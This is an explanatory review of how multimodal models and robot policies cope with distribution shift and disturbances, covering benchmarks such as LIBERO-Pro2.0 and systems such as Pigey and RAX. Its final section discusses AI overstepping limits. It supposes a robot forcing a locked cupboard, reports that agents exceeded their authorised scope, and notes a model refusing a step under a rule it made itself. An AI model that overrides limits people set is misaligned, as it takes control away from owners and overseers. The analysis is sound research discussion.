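Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for the second and fourth tests but less so for motor faults. MOOSA did best on the last three tests and second best in the kitchens. But the method that did best in the kitchens did worst on motor faults, below even ordinary training, so results on one kind of task can be a poor predictor of results on another.

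Adding more sources did not reliably help either. On the test with new performers, adding sound to video and optical flow (how each part of the picture moves) improved only five of the nine methods. Extra sources can make training harder because the modalities compete. Suppose a model predicts an action by adding contributions from video and sound, either of which could predict it perfectly alone. If the sound signal is a fifth as strong, ordinary training from zero weights ends with video supplying 96% of the answer and sound 4%. Learning stops once the error is gone, and video removes most of it before the model has learned much from sound. If the video then fails, the model's answer is only 4% of what it should be.

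The benchmark results show a similar pattern. On the same test, removing the sound lowered the methods' accuracy by 0.3 to 3.2 points, while removing the video lowered it by 36.5 to 43.9. Blurring the video lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points, and adding wind noise to the sound lowered it by 1 to 4 points for most methods. Some of this dependence on video is reasonable, since video probably reveals more about an action than sound does, and a good weighting rule would favour it. But hiding either the video or the sound at random during training reduced these drops in accuracy, so the models had evidently learned less from sound than they could have. Robot policies that receive both pictures and instructions can similarly ignore the instructions.

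Performance on intact inputs poorly predicted performance on damaged ones. The method that ranked second on clean video and sound fell to seventh when the inputs were corrupted. The methods that handled blurred video best had all balanced the modalities in some way during training.

Dong and colleagues also tested image-text models that had not been trained on these datasets. The largest CLIP model reached 91.08% on the test with new performers, far above the best specialised method, even though it used no sound. CLIP had probably trained on similar pictures, since cartoons and animals are common on the web. In the kitchens it reached only 32.95%, well below the result of ordinary training. Training on varied pictures helped more than a second type of input when the visual style changed, which agrees with Fang and colleagues, but it did not prepare CLIP to distinguish similar actions filmed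 from the cook's point of view.

*Beyond Invariance* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of reliability to parts of a model's internal representation instead of whole modalities. Its method splits the representation into factors and replaces one factor at a time with its value from similar examples in another environment, such as another speaker. It removes a factor if the prediction hardly changes, keeps it if the prediction changes by a similar amount across environments, and reduces its weight if the effect is erratic. On the sentiment dataset MOSI, this raised accuracy under shift to 81.2%, compared with 79.7% for the strongest competitor. Dong and colleagues found gains of about this size unreliable from one dataset to another, and accuracy was still almost 10 points below the 90.9% that the method reached on familiar data.

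## Noticing and recovering from trouble during a task

A robot arm with good sight and touch can still fail if it acts too late on what it senses. In open-loop control, a machine plans its movements in advance and carries them out without checking the result, while in closed-loop control it keeps measuring the result and correcting its movements. Suppose an arm is reaching for a mug when someone slides the mug 10 cm to the left. An open-loop arm closes its gripper where the mug was. A closed-loop arm that removes half of the remaining error at each step is 5 cm off after one step and less than a millimetre off after seven.

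This works only if the measurements are up to date. If they are three steps old, the arm does nothing for three steps, reaches the mug after five, and then keeps correcting an error it has already removed. After seven steps it is 10 cm past the mug, and its swings keep growing. Smaller corrections would prevent this but take longer.

Many robot policies add a delay of their own. They predict a series of movements, called an action chunk, from one set of camera images and carry out K of them before using new images. If the arm makes f movements a second, it can take up to K/f seconds to respond to an event, plus the time the policy needs to calculate. At 20 movements a second, carrying out 32 movements before using new images adds a delay of up to 1.6 seconds, and a gripper moving at 25 cm a second travels 40 cm in that time.

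*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses chunks of movements for tasks that need coordination or precision, because chunks smooth the movement and limit the build-up of small errors. For tasks that need quick reactions, it has the robot choose one movement at a time.

### Seventeen policies under disturbance

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests how well policies cope with changes to LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks on which many policies now succeed almost every time. It defines 22 static shifts, such as a new camera angle, and 20 runtime changes, such as a blocked path, a dropped object or a gripper that stays open on its first grasp. It tests 17 policies on eight of the tasks, including putting cream cheese in a basket and putting a bowl in a drawer. The policies may have trained on the ordinary versions of these tasks, so the results measure robustness rather than task transfer.

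| Policy | Ordinary conditions (%) | Static shifts (%) | Runtime changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |
| Average of all 17 | 89.5 | 57.4 | 62.9 |

Success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% in ordinary conditions. Runtime changes lowered them by 26.5 percentage points on average, and by between 16.7 and 32.5 points for individual policies. The rankings also changed, with FastWAM 4.5 points ahead of π0.5 in ordinary conditions but 3.7 points behind it under runtime changes.

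Policies that succeeded more often in ordinary conditions still tended to succeed more often under runtime changes. Across the 17 policies, the published scores give a correlation of 0.94 between the two success rates, or 0.79 without the two weakest policies. But success in ordinary conditions was a poor predictor of how many points a policy lost under the changes (correlation −0.22).

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* concludes that static tests do not fully describe how a policy will handle runtime changes. This is true of particular changes but less so of averages. Average scores under static and runtime changes have a correlation of 0.95, or about 0.75 after accounting for ordinary success, so policies that handle changes present from the start unusually well also tend to handle later ones well. These figures are rough because five of the 17 policies are versions of OpenVLA.

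Matched changes made before and during a task could affect success very differently. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the place to put the object had moved before the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved partway through. A late change of destination can make the movement already under way wrong. When the camera moved instead, LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of attempts if it moved before the start and 60.8% if it moved partway through. X-VLA also did better in *LIBERO-MAX* when the camera moved during the task than when it moved beforehand.

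A policy that recovered well from one kind of trouble could fail at another. When an obstacle appeared on the arm's route, LingBot-VA succeeded in 92.5% of attempts, and no other policy exceeded 23%. But when the object dropped out of the gripper onto a reachable spot, LingBot-VA succeeded in about 1% of attempts, while π0.5 and MolmoAct2 succeeded in about two thirds. LingBot-VA is a world-action model, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. That alone can't explain its success with obstacles, because FastWAM and Cosmos Policy are also world-action models and succeeded in only 19% and 9% of the obstacle attempts.

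For most policies, the most damaging static shift was a change in the timing of control, such as a fixed delay. With this shift, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of attempts or fewer, while X-VLA succeeded in 71.7% and LingBot-VA in 86.7%. As in the example of the arm that overshoots the mug, old information can ruin a movement even when nothing in the scene has changed.

### Whether new images help

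A policy could fail after a disturbance because it ignores the new images or because it uses them badly. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* examined this by freezing the images that five policies received. Just before the event, the camera views stopped updating for about an eighth of the policy's usual number of decisions in a task. The score compares how much live images helped with and without a disturbance:

G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

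S₁ is the success rate with the disturbance and S₀ is the rate without it. A negative G means that live images helped less under the disturbance than in an ordinary run, but they may still have helped, as three cases show.

| Policy and disturbance | Undisturbed, live (%) | Undisturbed, frozen (%) | Disturbed, live (%) | Disturbed, frozen (%) | G (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, target moves | 97.1 | 45.6 | 5.4 | 0.0 | −46.1 |
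| π0.5, path blocked | 93.3 | 85.6 | 21.1 | 41.3 | −27.8 |
| π0.5, object dropped | 93.3 | 88.1 | 65.3 | 19.4 | +40.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT has the most negative score of the three, even though live images raised its success rate under the disturbance from 0% to 5.4%. The score is so low because freezing the images lowered success by 51.5 points in an undisturbed run, but could lower it by at most 5.4 points under the disturbance. G is therefore a poor measure of how a policy uses its cameras when the policy fails almost every time under a disturbance.

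When the path was blocked, four of the five policies did better with frozen images than with live ones, and Cosmos Policy rose from 9.0% to 50.0%. One possible reason is that the obstacle makes the images unfamiliar and disrupts movements that would otherwise have worked in some of the tasks. When the object dropped, however, π0.5 needed live images to find it. Both π0.5 and Cosmos Policy gained much more from live images after a drop than in an undisturbed run.

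Averaged over all 20 runtime changes, G was negative for all five policies, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. The policies receive the information they need but often can't use it to improve their movements.

### Looking more often, pausing and starting again

Long action chunks do not seem to be the main problem, since shortening them did not consistently help. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested the five policies on five changes that call for a new plan, such as a moved target or a blocked path, and varied how much of each chunk they carried out before looking again. Average success was 21.6% with the whole chunk, 24.1% with half, and 19.2% with an eighth. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy benefited from looking more often, Anchor-Align did better with longer stretches, and OpenVLA-OFT did poorly at every setting.

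Committing to long sequences of movements, or chunks, delays a policy's reaction but isn't the main reason these policies fail. A policy that can't get round a box gains little from detecting it a second earlier. Starting a new chunk every few movements may also make its motion less consistent, which is the problem chunks are meant to solve.

The developers also tested three interventions after each disturbance. In one, the robot replayed the movements of an undisturbed run. This lowered average success for every policy, by 16.8 to 40.8 points, but the effect depended on the disturbance. After the camera had moved, the robot succeeded in 98.8% of attempts when it replayed the recording made for π0.5, compared with 16.3% when π0.5 kept controlling it from the camera images. After the target had moved, the replay never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded in 50.4% of attempts. Ignoring the cameras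 works well when only the camera view has changed but fails when the scene itself has changed, so a robust arm has to tell these cases apart, much as an observer has to decide whether a light and a sound have the same source.

Returning the arm to its position before the disturbance changed average success by less than 3 percentage points for four of the five policies. Pausing raised it by 18.9 to 28.1 points for those four, but this result is hard to interpret because the disturbance may have ended before the robot resumed. After a pause, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts with a moved target and 93.1% with a moved camera, about as often as with no disturbance, which would be surprising if the target and camera had stayed in their new positions. The fifth policy, OpenVLA-OFT, did worse with pausing, succeeding about 49% of the time whatever the disturbance. It had done about as badly with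 frozen images and no disturbance, so it seems to depend on an uninterrupted run.

### Combined disturbances and robustness training

A system that can cope with each of two disturbances may still fail when both happen. π0.5 succeeded in 76.9% of attempts after the receiving container moved and in 65.3% after the object was dropped. If the two disturbances caused failures independently, it should succeed in about 50% of attempts when both happen, but it succeeded in 22.9%. Rewording the instruction did almost no harm on its own, with 94.2% success, but success fell to 17.5% when the object was also dropped.

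Some of the other drops may be due more to the test than to the policies. With a tighter opening and a recoloured object, five different policies succeeded in between 9.2% and 12.9% of attempts, although each had managed at least 69.6% with either change alone. Succeeding on only one of the eight tasks would give 12.5%, so the combination may have made the other seven nearly impossible for any policy.

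*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tests whether robustness learned on some tasks carries over to others. It fine-tunes π0.5 on 800 demonstrations with disturbances and 800 ordinary ones, then evaluates it on the eight held-out tasks. Each figure below averages a static and a runtime version of the same kind of change.

| Kind of change | π0.5 before training (%) | π0.5 after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a new position | 61.9 | 68.8 |
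| Destination in a new position | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 |
| Camera moved | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Robot's joints in a new position | 78.7 | 91.7 |
| All five | 47.9 | 70.1 |

The ability to get past an obstacle carried over to new tasks almost completely, but the ability to cope with a moved camera barely did. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* suggests that robustness transfers when the constraints of the task stay the same, and transfers less when the policy has to relearn how images relate to movements. A detour over a box is much the same movement whether the arm is carrying cheese or a bowl. A new camera angle changes where everything appears in the image, and the right correction depends on the angle.

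The 800 ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, so the held-out tasks were new to the extra training only in their disturbed form. The policy had practised putting the cheese in the basket and had practised avoiding obstacles in other tasks, but had not combined the two. It transferred a way of coping from one learned task to another, which does not show that it would cope with obstacles in a task it had never learned. Broad robustness training also does not always help. OpenVLA-OFT+, which had extra training on an earlier set of static disturbances, scored 63.8% under runtime changes, slightly below the 64.6% of the standard OpenVLA-OFT.

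### Practice on the real robot

Demonstrations rarely show a robot recovering from its own mistakes, because the people who record them try not to make any. A robot that practises by trial and error makes those mistakes and can learn to recover from them. The system of Lei and colleagues first learns by imitating people, using an average of 115 demonstrations for each of eight real tasks, including folding towels, unscrewing a nut and folding boxes. It then improves through two rounds of practice, totalling about 1,000 attempts per task.

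In most tasks, a person judged each attempt, and the robot earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, less small penalties for slow or jerky movement. Success averaged 67.8% for the better of two imitation methods, 91.8% after the first round of practice, and 100% after the second, which was tested over 1,000 attempts. In the first round, the system learned in batches from its stored attempts. In the second, it kept learning from its newest attempts to correct the rare failures that remained.

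The robots then worked with no further training while people interfered. The people pulled and dragged the towel, turned the nut the wrong way for up to four seconds, dragged a block that the robot was pushing, and pushed and tapped the box.

| Disturbance | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Towel pulled during grasping | 90 |
| Towel dragged before folding | 90 |
| Nut turned the wrong way | 100 |
| Block dragged away | 100 |
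| Box pushed, dragged and tapped | 100 |

The average was 96%. The towel, nut and box policies all committed to chunks of several movements at a time, and this did not prevent recovery from disturbances of this length. However, Lei and colleagues did not report pushing the imitation policies in the same way, so the results don't show how much of the resilience came from practice.

Changed conditions lowered success a little more, to an average of 90% over six tests. For example, the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts when pouring water instead of nuts, and in 80% when pushing its block past unfamiliar objects. After larger changes, such as a new container or an upside-down arrangement of bowling pins, the policies needed one to three hours of extra training. They then averaged 86.7% success, with 100% for the pins and for a different towel but only 60% for pouring into the new container.

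Each of these policies learned only one task, and Lei and colleagues leave transfer across tasks within a single policy to future work. Their results are the clearest case in robotics of strong recovery without broad skill, since a robot that resists a four-second tug on a nut can't fold a towel without further training.

### Checking the result and trying again

Recovery can also come from a separate program that monitors the task. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), Galanti, Shah and Dao built one called Pigey and tested it with robot skills that they left unchanged. A large vision-language model breaks an instruction into short steps and assigns each step to one of two existing skills, either the policy π0.5 or a planner that calculates grasps and collision-free paths. It then checks the outcome before starting the next step.

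After a grasp, Pigey reads a sensor in the gripper. If the gripper is empty, Pigey counts the grasp as a failure, even if the skill reported success. It then looks at the scene again and retries once, and after a second failure it switches to the other skill. Because Pigey looks before every grasp, it aims at the object's current position. When the planner works alone, it calculates the whole pick-and-place movement in advance, so it reaches for the object's old position if the object has moved.

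Galanti and colleagues ran 30 real tasks five times each. Four of the tasks tested recovery. In one, a person moved a roll of tape while the arm was reaching for it, and in another, a person took away the container the arm was grasping.

| Kind of task | π0.5 alone (%) | Planner alone (%) | Pigey (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick-and-place | 95 | 80 | 100 |
| Obstacles and hazards | 0 | 0 | 90 |
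| Recovery from a disturbance | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Both systems evidently had the skills needed for recovery, since they grasped objects well when nothing went wrong. They lacked a check on whether the grasp had worked and a way to decide what to do next. The comparison does not isolate the effect of checking, though, because Pigey also interprets the instruction and can choose between two skills.

The simulated tests also tested transfer. They used LIBERO-PRO, an older benchmark separate from *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Three of its six groups of tests swapped the objects' positions, and the other three changed the task. With swapped objects, π0.5 averaged 25% alone and 55% within Pigey. With changed tasks, it averaged less than 1% alone and 52% within Pigey. The same loop of planning, checking and retrying therefore improved both robustness and task transfer. Some of the gain comes from better tools,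 though, because in these simulations Pigey also had hand-written controllers for grasping and placing, which π0.5 alone lacked.

Pigey can miss a bad grasp that is hidden from the camera, and it can do only what its skills allow. Each step also requires a reply from a large model, so Pigey is poorly suited to fast disturbances.

### A robot program that its author revises

In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a language model write a robot's control program. Their system, RAX, gives the model access to the robot's cameras, force readings and motors, and a limited number of practice attempts. The model's weights stay fixed, so it learns by revising the program and keeping notes on what went wrong.

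On LIBERO-PRO's tests with swapped objects, RAX's programs succeeded in 76.0% of attempts, although the system had never practised on a swapped layout. Up to five more practice attempts per task on such layouts raised success to 84.4%, compared with 20.8% for π0.5. The longest tasks improved most, from 51.2% to 71.4%. RAX's programs locate every object afresh at the start of each attempt, so they measure a bowl's position rather than relying on one learned from demonstrations.

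The comparison favours RAX in some ways. Its programs had depth cameras, which raised scores by 17.3 points on average in other tests, and each program handled only one task. RAX also had up to 20 practice attempts per task and pictures of the finished result, while the learned policies had 50 demonstrations per task. The objects changed places before each attempt, not during it, so the shift was static.

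RAX's programs check their own work during a task, and when they meet a situation they can't handle, they stop and return control to the language model. In a stacking puzzle with two robot hands, for example, the program measures the disk after lifting it and grips again if the disk has risen less than half as far as the hand. On a real arm, one program had learned to find a cube hidden under a cup. The operator then put the cube inside an upright cup and turned the cup over. The program found no covering cup and stopped without moving. The model added a way to detect cubes inside upright cups, tested it on old and new recordings, and completed the task with the old routines for tracking and lifting the cup. When the operator replaced the cube with a red wedge, the revised program kept 20 of its 41 functions.

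Rewriting is slow, however. In another task, opening an air fryer and putting a banana in its basket, the first success took 72 minutes of the model's computing time, including exploration, while the finished program needed 18 seconds. Revision can prepare the robot for its next attempt or help if the robot can wait, but the robot's response to anything that happens in a fraction of a second depends on checks already in the program. Huang and colleagues describe individual runs on the real arm but give no success rates for such revisions.

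### Language-model agents that work with software

Language-model agents also run into trouble when they use software. An agent booking a trip may find that a flight has sold out or that the booking tool returns an error. Gaia2, a benchmark that Meta researchers released in 2025, simulates a phone-like environment in which messages arrive and conditions change while the agent works. Some of its tests require the agent to adapt to new information, and others make tools fail. Among the first models tested, stronger ones tended to score higher overall, but the models were noticeably better at searching for information and carrying out instructions than at adapting or coping with faulty tools. These models are now old, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

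Galanti and colleagues report that the loop in Pigey helped with seven different planning models. This suggests that a good part of recovery comes from the structure around a model, such as a sensor whose readings can contradict its output, and not only from the model's general skill.

### Obstacles and limits

In his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that success on long tasks and recovery from trouble are almost the same thing. Long tasks in the real world bring surprises that nobody planned for, and a system that gives up at each one, or drifts towards a different aim, will rarely finish. A system that finishes reliably must therefore keep finding ways back to its target. Soares calls this wanting in the behaviourist sense, which describes a pattern in what a system does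 and makes no claim about feelings. The target need not be the one its makers intended.

The obstacles to a system's goal can include limits that people have imposed. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a pan from a cupboard and the door won't open. The door may be stuck, or the owner may have locked it. A robot can be good at opening doors without being able to tell these cases apart, so one that has learned only to get the pan might force the lock.

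The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the link in a reply to the essay. He argued that AI systems were already handling longer and longer tasks, so if they did not develop the wanting that Soares describes, that should count as evidence against the theory. He also asked for concrete predictions about which tasks a system could not do without it. Results from robot policies give his reply some support, at least on short tasks. LingBot-VA got past almost every blocked path but almost never picked up a dropped object, which looks more like a collection of separate skills than a general tendency to reach a target whatever happens. However, Soares's argument concerns systems that succeed at tasks much longer and less predictable than, for example, putting cheese in a basket.

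Another reply is that a task's goal can include the limit. One of Pigey's tasks was to pick up a doll surrounded by other objects without displacing them, so an arm that swept the objects aside would have failed. The same skill then covers both getting past an obstacle and respecting a limit. This works for limits that somebody has thought to include, but a reward only for finishing the task gives a system no reason to respect the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope.

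A system can also respond to an obstacle by stopping or asking for help. After an unusual arm posture drove the robot's elbow into a camera, RAX's language model restricted the arm to natural postures that kept it clear of the cameras. Later, it refused to pick up a banana lying in front of that camera, because the forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the camera. It asked the operator to move the banana, which removed the obstacle without breaking the rule. However, the model had made that rule itself, so the case doesn't show how it would treat a limit that someone else had set and that kept it from finishing the task.
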